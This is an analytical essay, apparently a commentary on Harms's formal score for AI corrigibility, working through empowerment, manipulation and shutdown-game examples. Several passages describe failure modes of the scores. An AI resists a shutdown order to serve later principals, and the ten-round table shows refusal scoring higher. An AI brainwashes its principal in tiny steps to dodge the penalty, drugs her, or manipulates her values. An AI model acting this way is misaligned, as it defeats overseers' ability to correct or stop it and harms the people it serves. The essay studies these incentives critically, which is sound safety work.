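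Step 3 looks strange because it combines an action that fits one set of values with a person who holds another. Harms explains it as a test of whether the world would still look good if the good action had been a mistake. Suppose Alice loves pizza and orders it. Now suppose she instead loves broccoli and said "pizza" by accident. If pizza still arrives, the kitchen is responding to her order, but if broccoli arrives, her order had no effect.

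Harms's earlier measure compared the expected value when Alice acts with the expected value when she does nothing. He dropped it after considering an AI that can read her values from her body language and rearranges the universe to suit her as soon as she does anything. She gets everything she wants by acting and might get nothing by keeping still, so the earlier measure could give her an extremely high score. But it makes no difference which action she takes, and she would get the same result if she asked for a famine instead of a feast. The replacement measure gives her a score of zero, at least if her chance of keeping still doesn't depend on her values.

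The political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar distinction. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Harms's earlier version resembles decisiveness because it also uses inaction as the point of comparison. If an AI grants Alice's wishes even when she keeps still, Barry could call her lucky. But if the AI waits for her to move before granting them, trying improves her chances, so she counts as decisive even though she can't control the result. Harms's final version handles both cases by comparing trying for what she wants with trying for something else.

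### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's worked example, Alice is a queen with many servants, and the Domain is what she eats. The only foods are broccoli, cake and pizza, and her values give them utilities of −50, 10 and 80 on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. Her servants know her tastes only from her orders. They bring the food she orders 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two 15 per cent of the time.

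Alice gets pizza if she orders it and the servants get it right, or if she orders something else and they bring pizza by mistake. The probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.645$$

The remaining probability is split evenly between cake and broccoli, at 0.1775 each. The expected value of her dinner is therefore

$$0.645 \times 80 + 0.1775 \times 10 + 0.1775 \times (-50) = 44.5$$

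For the baseline, Alice orders according to randomly drawn values. Harms assumes here that $Q$ gives each food a whole number from −100 to 100, with each number equally likely. Each food is then equally likely to be the favourite, so Alice is equally likely to order and receive any of them. The baseline is therefore the average of her real utilities, (80 + 10 − 50)/3, about 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, about 31, or roughly 15 per cent of the distance from the worst possible utility to the best.

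If the servants always bring what she orders, the expected value rises to 70 and the baseline stays the same. Her local power is then about 57 (Harms writes 56). It would be about 67 if she never ordered the wrong thing.

If the servants instead read her body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, Alice eats pizza every night. This is worth 80 to her, more than anything the obedient servants managed. But her local power is zero, because in both lines of the formula the servants read the imagined values $v'$ and serve whatever food $v'$ ranks highest. Her order makes no difference, so both lines come to 13.3 and cancel.

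Harms doesn't consider servants who never bring what she ordered and choose at random between the other two foods, but the same arithmetic gives them a negative score.

| Servants | Average value of her real dinners | Top line of the formula | Baseline | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the right food 70% of the time | 44.5 | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always obey | 70 | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
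| Read her body language and ignore her orders | 80 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Never bring what she ordered | −15 | −15 | 13.3 | −28.3 |

Harms thinks zero is the right measure of Alice's power in the example of the servants who read body language. If her actions have no effect on how well things go, she has no power, even though she is getting what she wants. He drew the same distinction in his exchange with Seth Herd.

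Suppose Alice's servants intend to obey, but can tell from her face when she has ordered the wrong thing and quietly bring the right one. If they catch every mistake, the formula again gives her zero power, because she gets the food her values favour whatever she orders. The servants could avoid this by asking whether she meant pizza and then doing as she says. Cora does much the same in the stories when she asks Prince to confirm a strange order.

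These numbers also depend on the scale. Harms puts all possible values on the same range, from −100 to 100, so that he can compare them without giving more weight to values that happen to use bigger numbers. He doesn't stretch Alice's values until pizza is worth 100 and broccoli −100, because that would assume that food is all she cares about. A queen who cared a tenth as much about every food would have a tenth of Alice's local power with the same servants. So local power depends partly on how much somebody has at stake and partly on how well the servants obey.

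### Where the imagined values come from

Harms decided against drawing $v'$ from $P$, which would give each set of values the probability that Alice holds it, because an AI could then raise her local power by changing how predictable her values are.

In the extreme case where everybody is certain what Alice values, $v'$ always equals $v$, so the two lines of the formula are identical and her local power is zero even if the servants obey perfectly. Harms describes this as a fatalistic frame, in which her values no longer count as meaningfully causing her choices.

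Making her values less predictable has the opposite effect. Take the servants who always obey, and suppose that $v'$ matches Alice's real values with probability $p$ and is otherwise random, as before. Her local power is then

$$(1-p) \times 56.7$$

This comes to 5.7 when $p$ is 0.9 and 51 when $p$ is 0.1. An AI that couldn't improve the service could still raise her score ninefold by making her values nearly impossible to predict. Harms calls designing an AI to do this "a really bad idea". If the score were negative, as it is with the servants who never bring what she ordered, the AI would instead raise it by making her values more predictable.

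Both incentives disappear if someone specifies $Q$ in advance and nothing the AI does can alter it. Any fixed distribution would work. Harms chose one that favours simple values, and admits the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A uniform distribution works for three foods and whole numbers, but in most realistic cases there are infinitely many possible value functions, and they can't all have the same positive probability.

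He says that the probability of a value function should be inversely proportional to its complexity. If complexity means the length of the shortest description, the probabilities would add up to infinity, so they have to fall off faster as descriptions get longer. The designer also has to choose the language for the descriptions, which matters because values that are easy to state in one language may take pages in another. Neither problem seems fatal, but both leave the designer with decisions that could affect the result.

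To get from local power to power, Harms draws $v$ from $Q$ as well and takes the average:

$$\text{power}(x) = E_{v\sim Q}\,[\text{localPower}(x,v)]$$

Alice's actual values no longer enter the calculation. The number measures how well her situation would respond to her if she wanted one thing rather than another. With the uniform $Q$ from the dinner example, the servants who are right 70 per cent of the time give her a power of about 23, and the obedient ones about 43. Both figures are lower than her local power, because she likes pizza more than a random person likes their favourite food. The servants who read her body language still give her zero.

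Barry also thought of power as counterfactual. *Power and Luck* quotes him as calling it an ability to overcome resistance, whether or not there is any. Harms's average goes further and includes what the person might have wanted but doesn't. An AI can therefore tell, without knowing what Alice likes, that obedient servants empower her.

But the average may give little weight to the values she actually has. Suppose a menu has a thousand dishes, and Alice's servants obey every order except one for the dish she loves. Under a uniform $Q$, that dish is the favourite only once in a thousand draws, so her measured power barely falls even though she never gets the dinner she wants. Simplicity weighting could make this better or worse, depending on how simple her tastes are. Human values are probably not simple, and Harms considers them much more complex than corrigibility.

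### Forcing an easy order

Any measure based on whether people get what they ask for gives the AI an incentive to influence what they ask for. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes a general form of this failure. Suppose somebody tells an AI to satisfy human preferences, and the AI interprets this as maximising any goal the human agrees to. It then does best by getting the human to agree to whichever goal is easiest to achieve.

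If pizza is the easiest food to provide, an AI that wants Alice to have a lot of power might seem to have a similar reason to make her order pizza. Harms showed in a comment that it doesn't. If she orders pizza whatever she values, the action is the same in both lines of the formula:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{power}(x) =\;& E_{v\sim Q,\; v'\sim Q,\; d\sim P(D\mid x,v',\text{pizza})}\,[v(d)] \\ -\;& E_{v\sim Q,\; v'\sim Q,\; d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',\text{pizza})}\,[v(d')] = 0\end{aligned}$$

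The two lines are now the same expression with different letters, so they cancel and Alice's power is zero, no matter how much she likes pizza or how reliably it arrives. In Harms's words, power comes from "the causal relationship between values and actions", and forcing the order breaks that relationship. Power is also zero if Alice can order freely but the kitchen has only pizza, because the outcome is the same whatever she says. A reader who had been discussing the formula with Harms accepted that it worked when the principal acts only once.

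The proof breaks one of Harms's assumptions, that every action keeps at least a tiny probability, but its conclusion still holds if the AI forces the order only some of the time. Suppose the AI forces the order with probability $f$ and otherwise leaves Alice alone. The forced orders contribute equally to both lines and cancel, so her power is $(1-f)$ times what it would have been without the interference. If the AI forces half her orders to the obedient servants, her power falls from about 43 to about 21. Harms suspected more generally that any pressure on the principal's actions that doesn't come from their values is disempowering.

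As stated, this needs an exception when power is already negative. If the servants never bring what Alice orders, her power is about −21, and forcing her to order pizza every time would raise it to zero. But an AI that can control what she says can probably also get the kitchen to obey her, which would raise her power much more. The exception matters only when the AI can influence the person but can't make the rest of the world respond to them.

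The proof covers an AI that overrides Alice's choice, but not one that makes her love pizza and then lets her order freely. Her power is an average over everything she might have wanted, so her actual tastes don't affect it, and the AI neither gains nor loses by changing them.

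## Turning power into a score for corrigibility

Harms's measure of power describes a person's situation, whatever brought it about. To score an AI, he needs the difference that the AI makes. He therefore takes the principal's expected power under the AI's policy, $\pi$, and subtracts their expected power under the null policy, $\pi_0$, in which the AI does nothing. He calls the result empowerment:

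$$\text{empowerment}(\pi) = E_{x\sim P(X\mid \pi)}[\text{power}(x)] - E_{x'\sim P(X\mid \pi_0)}[\text{power}(x')]$$

The policy counts as part of the environment $x$, and Harms pretends that it lies upstream of everything else there. The AI can still react to events, because a policy already specifies its response to every situation. A doctor with a policy of giving a certain treatment for a certain symptom doesn't need a new policy for each patient who has that symptom.

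In the Queen Alice example, if the AI does nothing, her servants bring the right food 70 per cent of the time and her power is about 23.4. If the AI trains them to obey perfectly, her power rises to about 42.5, so this policy has an empowerment of about 19. If it trains them to read her face and ignore her orders, her power falls to zero and the empowerment is −23.4.

Alice's actual values don't affect her power, so an AI that maximises empowerment has no reason to protect them. Harms warns that it would reshape them entirely if that gave her more power. Suppose Alice is timid and often orders food she doesn't want, and the AI has a drug that would make her decisive but also cruel. Once she has taken it, her orders follow her values more closely, whatever those values now are. Her measured power goes up and the cruelty doesn't lower it, so the AI gives her the drug.

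### Blocked paths and misleading truths

Harms wanted the score to count changes to the principal's values as manipulation. He approached manipulation through physical cases, most of which people would normally call force. Somebody who hijacks your body, imprisons you or kills you leaves you unable to choose anything freely. Handcuffs are a milder version of prison, and it is milder still to stand in your way, make so much noise that you can't hear a friend speak, or shine a light in your eyes to ruin your night vision.

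Even standing in someone's way is hard to rule out with a simple instruction. Harms imagines a person walking around a grid and planting flags on whichever tiles they like, while an AI controls a robot on the same grid. The robot could be in the way on any tile, since the person might want to reach any of them. A ban on violence wouldn't prevent this. To keep out of the way, the AI has to guess where the person is going.

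The exception is when the robot stays on the tile where it started. The person is then no worse off than if the robot were there with no AI controlling it, so Harms doesn't think the AI has manipulated anybody. But once the AI moves the robot for some other purpose, such as making paperclips, it must either keep clear of the person or put everything back when the person comes near. The null policy provides the same baseline in the formula, which counts only the difference between what happens when the AI acts and what would have happened had it done nothing.

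Changing what people believe can block them too. A lie closes off options the listener would otherwise have considered, and true statements chosen to suggest something false can do the same. The AI may also steer someone's attention with true statements so that they think less clearly about what matters to them. Silence is the safe choice here, like staying on the starting tile. An AI that has to talk needs some idea of what the other person is trying to think about to avoid interfering.

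None of this depends on whether the person likes the result. Harms thinks that stopping someone from harming themselves is still manipulation, and that an AI can empower someone who then chooses badly. He even suggests that "manipulation", as he uses the word, means the same as "disempowerment".

Harms's formula for power doesn't support equating manipulation with loss of power, however, because a conversation can also change what someone wants, and the formula doesn't measure that change. So when he turned to the mathematics, he gave manipulation two components, loss of power and change of values.

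### The two formulas

For the second ingredient he uses a similarity term, sim, which compares two probability distributions over the principal's values. One describes what the principal is likely to value under the AI's policy, and the other what they would be likely to value under the null policy. The term is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Here Harms uses $P$ and not the fixed distribution $Q$, because the aim is to protect the values that the principal is actually likely to have. His formula for manipulation is

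$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1+\max(0,\,-\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)} - 1$$

If the AI does nothing, the fraction is 1/1 and manipulation is zero. Manipulation is also zero if the AI empowers the principal without changing their values. Taking power away increases the top of the fraction, and changing values shrinks the bottom. The bottom never reaches zero because Harms has ruled out zero probabilities.

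He first meant to use this measure as one part of a points system for the shutdown game, in which the AI would lose 200 points for manipulating the principal. But nearly everything an AI does has some tiny chance of changing somebody's values, so nearly everything would incur the full fine. He decided that the points and thresholds were "fake", and that all of them were stand-ins for corrigibility, which he might as well try to measure directly:

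$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

Harms explains the choice to multiply the two ingredients in connection with manipulation. Adding them would require an exchange rate, and he saw no way to decide, for example, how much change in someone's values is worth 15 units of power, or what those units would be. With a product, he argued, both factors need to be high for the result to reach its maximum.

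He offers one example of a suitable sim, $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th set of values under the AI's policy and $q_i$ is its probability under the null policy, then

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Harms works no numbers through it, but a small case shows how strict it is. Suppose Alice might hold one of two sets of values, and they differ only in whether she cares about animals. If the AI does nothing, there is a 90 per cent chance that she won't care and a 10 per cent chance that she will. If the AI gives her an honest, balanced talk on moral philosophy, the chances become 50/50. Then

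$$D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51, \qquad \text{sim} = e^{-0.51} \approx 0.6$$

The talk lowers the AI's score by 40 per cent. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise Alice's empowerment by two thirds. Because sim multiplies the whole score, the loss from the same talk grows with everything else the AI does for her. The AI loses 4 points if her empowerment is 10, and 400 if it is 1,000.

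Harms acknowledged this problem when he published the formula. He wrote that his measure discourages the AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy with them. The AI might also brainwash its principal into unlearning what they had learned from it. He knew of no better formula and kept this one because it was good enough for toy problems.

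### What the product permits

Because the score is a product, cutting sim by a given percentage lowers it exactly as much as cutting empowerment by the same percentage. An AI that can give Alice enough power will therefore accept some change in her values. Suppose it can empower Alice by 50 without affecting her values, or by 100 in a way that changes them as much as the philosophy talk did. The first option scores 50 × 1 = 50 and the second scores 100 × 0.6 = 60, so the AI chooses the second.

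The choice of sim determines how much value change the AI will accept in exchange for power. Harms requires only that sim run from 0 to 1, and both $e^{-D}$ and $e^{-2D}$ do. With $e^{-2D}$, the second option scores 100 × 0.36 = 36 and the AI takes the first. So the designer still has to decide how much a change of values matters when choosing sim.

If empowerment is negative, the product works backwards:

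| What the AI does | Empowerment | sim | Manipulation | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowers Alice and leaves her values alone | 50 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Empowers her more and changes her values | 100 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 60 |
| Takes power from her and leaves her values alone | −20 | 1 | 20 | −20 |
| Takes power from her and changes her values | −20 | 0.6 | 34 | −12 |

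In the last two rows, the AI takes the same amount of power from Alice, but in one of them it also changes her values. That change makes it more manipulative under the first formula but more corrigible under the second, because a smaller sim raises a negative score toward zero.

A perfect maximiser would never choose either row, because it can always do nothing and score zero. The reversal matters if somebody uses the score to compare imperfect agents, or if doing nothing isn't an option. An easy fix is to divide by sim when empowerment is negative, as the manipulation formula does, which puts the last two rows in the right order.

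### Outside influences

A commenter pointed out a more serious problem. The AI has to keep the principal's values close to what they would have been if it had done nothing, even if other people would have changed them. So the AI can't defend its principal against manipulation by others, perhaps even if the principal asks it to.

Suppose a propagandist will move Alice from 90/10 to 50/50 unless somebody intervenes, so the baseline is 50/50. If the AI blocks the propaganda and she stays at 90/10, sim is about 0.69, so the AI loses 31 per cent of its score for protecting her. If the AI stands aside, sim is 1. (Sim was 0.6 in the earlier example, where the shift went the other way, because the divergence isn't symmetric.)

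Harms agreed, called his version "obviously inadequate", and thought the problem was worse than the reader had said. The AI couldn't even let the principal use a general-purpose tool, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. At the extreme, it might manipulate the principal on behalf of the people who would have done so if it weren't there.

His partial repair was to change the baseline so that the comparison covers only the present moment. In this thought experiment, the AI runs a quantum coin toss every minute, with a one in $10^{30}$ chance of freezing for that minute, and otherwise behaves normally. The null policy now means only that the AI froze this minute. The baseline becomes roughly what the principal values at present when the AI isn't doing anything to them. If the principal orders a fortress, the AI can build it. Over the years, the principal's values may end up far from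 what they would have been if the AI had been permanently frozen, but freezing for any single minute would have made hardly any difference.

This would let the AI defend Alice, and would also let it teach her philosophy if it went slowly enough. But it would penalize slow brainwashing just as lightly. Suppose the AI moves her from 90/10 to 50/50 in 400 steps of a tenth of a percentage point, one each minute, with each step measured against the previous one. For small steps, the divergence shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step size quarters the divergence per step and only doubles the number of steps. Even if the AI's score is multiplied by the sims for all 400 steps, their product is about 0.999. In just under seven hours, the AI has brought about the same change as the single talk, but has lost roughly 0.1 per cent of its score instead of 40 per cent.

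The same reader objected more broadly that people who don't understand human values can hardly tell whether an AI is manipulating them, a question Harms's formula left open. This weakens part of corrigibility's appeal, which is that it seems to let developers build a safe AI without first understanding those values. The reader felt "a bit rug-pulled" after the optimism of the earlier parts, and suggested that Harms should have said from the start that his idea depends heavily on a notion of non-manipulation that nobody can yet formalise.

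Harms apologised and admitted that under his formula the machine must develop at least a rough understanding of human values, so that it knows what to avoid disrupting. He still thought corrigibility could spare developers from having to understand those values in advance. Both can be true, since a machine may learn something that its makers can't write down. But this doesn't answer the reader's worry about checking, because if the makers have no account of which changes to a person's values are acceptable, they can't easily tell whether the machine has learned the right account.

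This worry predates the formula. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) discussed AI conversations that change a person's values, and thought even the narrower problem of making an AI's answers informative or accurate was unsolved. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that if a useful concept like corrigibility exists, nobody had defined it precisely yet.

### An approved amount of influence

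Another reader proposed that each instruction should permit a certain amount of influence. If the principal says "teach me about philosophy", the AI shouldn't try to keep them from ever changing their mind, nor nudge them with subtly chosen framings. It should consider the simple ways of carrying out the instruction and prefer one with a typical amount of influence. If it thinks it may exert more or less influence than the principal wants, it should ask first. Measures that only protect the principal's safety and lines of communication wouldn't count against it.

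Neither the reader nor Harms wrote this as a formula, but one version changes only the baseline. It compares Alice's values with those she would have after an ordinary philosophy talk, rather than those she would have if the AI did nothing. If an ordinary talk leaves her at 50/50, an AI that gives one has a sim of 1. An AI that contrives to keep her at 90/10 has a sim of 0.69, and so does one that pushes her to 10/90.

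Harms thought something like this might work, but worried about how the AI would use the influence it was allowed. He imagined a Propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI with permission to influence its principal a little could trade that influence for the Propagandist's resources. The reader accepted the point and added that the kind of influence, as well as the amount, should be unsurprising for the task.

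The reader wasn't sure, though, that the AI should turn the Propagandist down without asking the principal, who might see the new values as an improvement and the payment as free money. For example, Prince's insurance company might want to bribe him to stop smoking. The AI could describe the offer and let him decide, as Cora does with most things.

The proposal seems closer to ordinary ideas about manipulation than Harms's own formula does. People don't usually accuse a teacher of manipulating students just because the students change their minds. But most of the difficulty is now in deciding what counts as "typical". If the AIs that people are used to are already manipulative, a typical amount of influence may be too much.

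### Whether the score is a utility function

The corrigibility score isn't a utility function in the usual sense, though Harms introduced it as one that is "about corrigibility per se". This is because sim compares only overall distributions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of coming to care about animals if the AI leaves her values alone. The AI can push her towards caring, which raises the chance to 90%, or away from it, which lowers it to 10%. Either push also makes her more decisive, which raises her empowerment from 80 to 100. The AI tosses a fair coin before acting, and its policy specifies an action for each result.

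| If heads | If tails | Overall chances | sim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | Leave her alone | 50/50 | 1 | 80 |
| Push towards | Push towards | 90/10 | 0.69 | 69 |
| Push away | Push away | 10/90 | 0.69 | 69 |
| Push towards | Push away | 50/50 | 1 | 100 |
| Push away | Push towards | 50/50 | 1 | 100 |

If the AI always pushes Alice in the same direction, it scores lower than if it leaves her alone. If the coin determines the direction, the AI gets the highest possible score, even though it pushes her just as hard. Even if the AI reliably gave her the opposite of the values she would otherwise have reached, sim would still be 1, provided both outcomes were equally likely to begin with.

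An agent that maximises expected utility can't rank the options like this, because the expected utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results and can't exceed the higher one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if its preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions. One of them, independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The corrigibility score violates this condition. Empowerment alone satisfies it, since it is an ordinary average over environments, so the violation comes from sim.

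Some people doubt that expected utility can accommodate corrigibility. Harms replies that utility can depend on history as well as on the final physical state of the world. This history includes which options the agent gave up and whether it took the default action. He says the doubters often assume that utility must depend on the final state alone, such as the number of paperclips. He wants the AI to care about its relationship with its principal, which is partly a matter of history and may be impossible to work out from the final state. Harms quotes with approval the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes, who had similarly argued that corrigibility isn't a property of where the future ends up.

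This is a good reply to the general doubt, but it doesn't work for this score. Suppose the coin has come up tails. If the AI would have pushed Alice towards caring on heads, its policy scores higher if it now pushes her away, and vice versa. The two cases have the same actual history and differ only in what the AI would have done on heads. No assignment of utilities to histories can produce both preferences, because one requires "tails, then away" to be worth more than "tails, then towards", and the other requires the reverse.

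One could include the AI's whole policy in the description of each outcome. No two policies would then share an outcome, so a policy's score could serve as the utility of all its outcomes. But any ranking of policies can be turned into a utility function this way. Elliott Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorems described earlier, made this kind of objection when he and Harms argued about a different proposal. He gave the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting its money and will probably change its ways, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. We can't use the theory to predict what an agent will do until we specify what it has preferences about, and Thornley added that richer preferences may be harder to train into an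 agent reliably. Harms himself thinks it unhelpful to call a rock an agent that wants to do nothing, although the mathematics allows it.

The score can still rank whole policies, which is all that Harms's formula requires. But an AI that reconsiders its plans may not stick to them. Once the coin has landed, pushing Alice scores 69 and leaving her alone scores 80, so an AI that rescores its options drops the plan that looked best before the toss. To get the 100 points, it has to push Alice even though that now scores lower, for the sake of a coin result that didn't occur.

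A natural fix is to measure, in each possible environment, how far the AI moved Alice from the values she would have had there if it had done nothing, and to average only afterwards. The opposite pushes would then no longer cancel. But the AI would need to know what those values would have been, and Harms has said, in criticising utility indifference, that he knows of no theory of counterfactuals that seems to him coherent and complete.

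## The shutdown button and the passage of time

Before he had a formula, Harms tried to solve MIRI's shutdown game with a hand-made list of points. In that game the agent acts, the principal may order it to stop, and the agent acts again. His agent starts from a baseline of 0 and scores as follows:

- +50 if the principal exists and is able to give commands that reflect their preferences;
- +100 if the agent followed the principal's commands, including any command to shut down;
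- −200 if the agent took actions to manipulate the principal, which includes disabling or killing them.

Harms assumes that the principal ordered some paperclips before the game began, so the agent can collect the 100 points only by making them. The paperclips earn nothing in themselves. Harms doesn't add up the totals, but they show why he chose these numbers.

| What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|
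| Makes paperclips, leaves the principal free, stops if told to | 150 |
| Leaves the principal free but ignores an order to stop | 50 |
| Frightens the principal into ordering a shutdown, then obeys | −50 at best |
| Kills the principal and goes on making paperclips | −100 at best |

The penalty is larger than the two rewards combined. An agent that manipulates its principal scores at most −50, while one that avoids manipulation but fails at everything else scores 0. Manipulation is therefore the worse choice however many paperclips are at stake, which avoids the problem with the agent that encased its button in concrete.

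This agent usually prefers to keep running because that makes it easier to protect its principal and follow commands. Harms relies on the agent's stronger aversion to manipulation to stop it from acting on that preference. The first rule also gives the agent a reason to repair a broken stop button, a reason that an agent built on utility indifference would lack.

He called the scheme a sketch because it depends on the words "manipulate" and "followed", which are hard to define outside a toy problem. The penalty is also flat, so an agent that is sure it has already manipulated somebody loses nothing more by doing it again.

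### One order

The corrigibility score was meant to replace these points with something less arbitrary. In the shutdown game, a policy specifies the AI's early action and its late action for every combination of the principal's values and behavior. This assumes that the AI knows the principal's values perfectly. Harms argued that this knowledge would make no difference. The principal's actual values appear in the score only in the similarity term, so he expected the late action to depend only on what the principal did. He later found that this step was wrong, which invalidates the result below.

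On this argument, the AI should use its early action to prepare. It leaves the principal's values alone, makes itself able to carry out a wide range of orders, and helps the principal to express what they want, for instance by giving them a way to put it into words and encouraging them to use it. In the ideal case the principal's action reveals their values completely, and the AI is powerful enough to bring about whatever outcome those values rank highest. The principal's power is then approximately

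$$\text{power} \approx E_{v\sim Q,\; v'\sim Q}\Big[\max_{d} v(d) - v\big(\arg\max_{d'} v'(d')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the value of the best possible outcome, judged by $v$. The second is the value, also judged by $v$, of a world arranged to suit someone else. The expression no longer depends on the environment, because the AI has already removed every obstacle between what the principal wants and what happens.

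Queen Alice's power over her dinner is about 43 when her servants are obedient. It rises to about 50, the maximum for that menu, if the AI also helps her stop ordering the wrong dish by accident.

Suppose the principal almost certainly wants the AI switched off, and the AI knows it. The AI still doesn't use its early action to shut down, because then it couldn't respond to any other order, and the score counts all the orders the principal might have given under other values, however unlikely those values are. Instead, it prepares and waits. When the principal says "shut down please" or presses the button, the AI shuts down, because that is the response that lets the principal's values shape the outcome.

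Harms's AI waits for the instruction to shut down, as Cora does in the stories, whereas an agent that served its principal's wishes directly would have switched itself off without being asked. Waiting is a drawback if the principal wants the AI off and has no way to say so, although the AI then has a strong reason to give them one.

The argument does well on most of MIRI's five desiderata. The AI shuts down when told. Blocking the button would remove one way for the principal to express their values, and tricking the principal into pressing it would weaken the link between values and actions, so both lower the score. The argument also does better on the building site example. The AI has a reason to install working brakes, because machines that can't halt would limit what it can do when the order comes.

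But the fifth desideratum, that the agent otherwise does its normal job, is missing. "Making paperclips" stands for all the useful work an AI is supposed to do before anyone tells it to stop. Harms's AI acts before the principal speaks, but only to prepare. A complete solution must let the principal give at least two orders, one to start work and another to stop.

### Many orders, counted equally

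People change between orders, but in the one-order version the principal's values come before their action, so nothing the AI does afterwards can influence those values. Harms therefore gives each moment its own Values, Actions and Environment. The AI acts within the Environment, which also carries effects from one moment to the next. For example, what somebody values on Monday changes their brain, which affects what they value on Tuesday. He keeps a single Domain for the whole period because people can care about both the future and the past.

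Each moment then has its own measure of power, which treats the principal's values and actions at all other times as part of the environment. Harms first tried the simplest way of combining them, which is to score each of the $T$ moments separately and take the average:

$$\text{averageCorrigibility}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \text{empowerment}_t(\pi)\times \text{sim}\big(P(V_t\mid\pi),\,P(V_t\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

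In effect, the AI serves a series of principals who are the same person at different times, and all of them count equally. Harms found three problems with this and thought any one of them was enough to reject it.

An early command can bind the AI permanently. Suppose that on the first day the principal orders the AI to turn everything within reach into paperclips. Carrying out the order would give the first-day principal more power. That remains true however often the principal later says they have changed their mind, so the AI still has a reason to obey the original order.

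Harms wasn't sure whether this was a blessing or a curse. It would also stop a principal who develops a brain tumour from undoing an earlier order to make the world good. But for an agent that is supposed to be correctable, it looks like a failure. Suppose only one order can settle some outcome, and settling it is worth 50 to whoever gives that order. Over ten days, the average is 5 whichever day's order the AI follows. The average therefore gives no priority to a correction, which is a later order that replaces an earlier one.

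The AI may also refuse to shut down, because obeying would deprive all the later principals of a powerful and obedient agent. Harms says only that it is "less clear" that shutting down is correct when many moments are still to come, but a simple example makes the problem stark. Suppose there are ten rounds, each worth 50 if the AI serves the principal in that round and 0 if it doesn't, and the order to stop comes in round two.

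| Response to the order | Rounds that count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 and 2 | (2 × 50)/10 = 10 |
| Refuse, then obey all other orders | All except 2 | (9 × 50)/10 = 45 |

The AI does better by refusing if the order comes before round nine. Refusing and obeying tie in round nine, and obeying is better in round ten. Harms's success with a single order therefore depended on the AI having no later principal to serve.

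These numbers overstate how much power the principal loses in round two when the AI refuses to shut down, because the formula averages over every order the principal might have given, and the AI ignores only one of them. But a policy of never stopping loses some power in every round. If a tenth of the principal's power in each round comes from being able to switch the AI off, that policy also averages 45. An AI that stops when told averages 50 if nobody gives the order and 10 if somebody gives it in round two. An AI following the formula would therefore keep a promise to shut down only if it thought the chance of such an order was below one in eight.

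The principal can't change the AI's refusal by saying that they will never need the button again. The score treats later principals as people who might want almost anything, so evidence about what they will actually want doesn't change the calculation. For the same reason, Harms can imagine the AI refusing to use up resources that somebody might want later.

The remaining problem comes from comparing the principal's values with those they would have if the AI did nothing. Over a long period, the principal would presumably switch off an AI that did nothing and build another. If the replacement would gradually change the principal's values, the baseline includes that change, and the real AI scores higher if it makes the same change.

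Here the AI brainwashes its principal to match what another machine would have done, but unlike the propagandist who set out to change Alice's values, that machine never existed. Harms adds that the pressure to brainwash is self-reinforcing, because the more reason this AI has to brainwash its principal, the more likely it is that its replacement would have done so too.

### Giving more weight to the present

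For these reasons, Harms thought the AI should give much more weight to the principal as they are now. That is awkward to express in a score for policies, because a policy covers every situation at once and doesn't single out any moment as the present.

Harms first requires the AI's policy to use the same table of actions at all times, with the same kinds of input and the same available actions. Separate tables for Monday and Tuesday would depend directly on the day, which a real AI has to work out from clocks, memories and other evidence. The AI can still behave differently on different days, for example by following the rule "if I can see a record of Monday's action, say 'late'; otherwise say 'early'". But if its inputs are identical on Monday and Tuesday, it has to choose in the same way on both.

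Harms now weights the score by the AI's estimate of what time it is. Each moment's weight, which was $1/T$ in the average, becomes the probability, given the AI's evidence, that it is the present moment. (Since the AI acts twice in each round, it also has to estimate which action it is taking.) As the AI becomes more certain of the time, it gives the past and future less weight. In the limit, it acts only to satisfy the principal's present values as their present actions express them.

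In the ten-round example, the rounds before the stop order count the same whether the AI obeys or refuses. The AI therefore obeys if the present round has more weight than all the later rounds combined. The plain average gave the present round one tenth of the weight and the later rounds eight tenths. If the present round has 90 per cent of the weight and the other nine rounds share the rest equally, obeying scores about 46 and refusing scores 5.

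The first day's order to make paperclips also has little or no weight by the second day. The copied brainwashing needs a separate fix. Harms suggested using the baseline from the quantum coin example, in which the AI is inactive only for the present moment.

Harms suspected that putting all the weight on the present might be going too far. One difficulty is that a sleeping person can't act on their values, so their measured power is zero whatever job the AI is doing. An AI that considered only the present would have no reason to finish work assigned before bedtime. Taken literally, the measure would give it a reason to wake its principal, because that would at least restore their ability to give orders.

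Spreading a little of the weight over nearby moments would help, and Harms hoped it might also lead the AI to check with its principal before acting. If the AI also had to avoid manipulating past and future principals, he hoped it might keep its tasks small and local, like Cora. He called both hopes wishful thinking and described his efforts as "more like a trailhead than a full solution".

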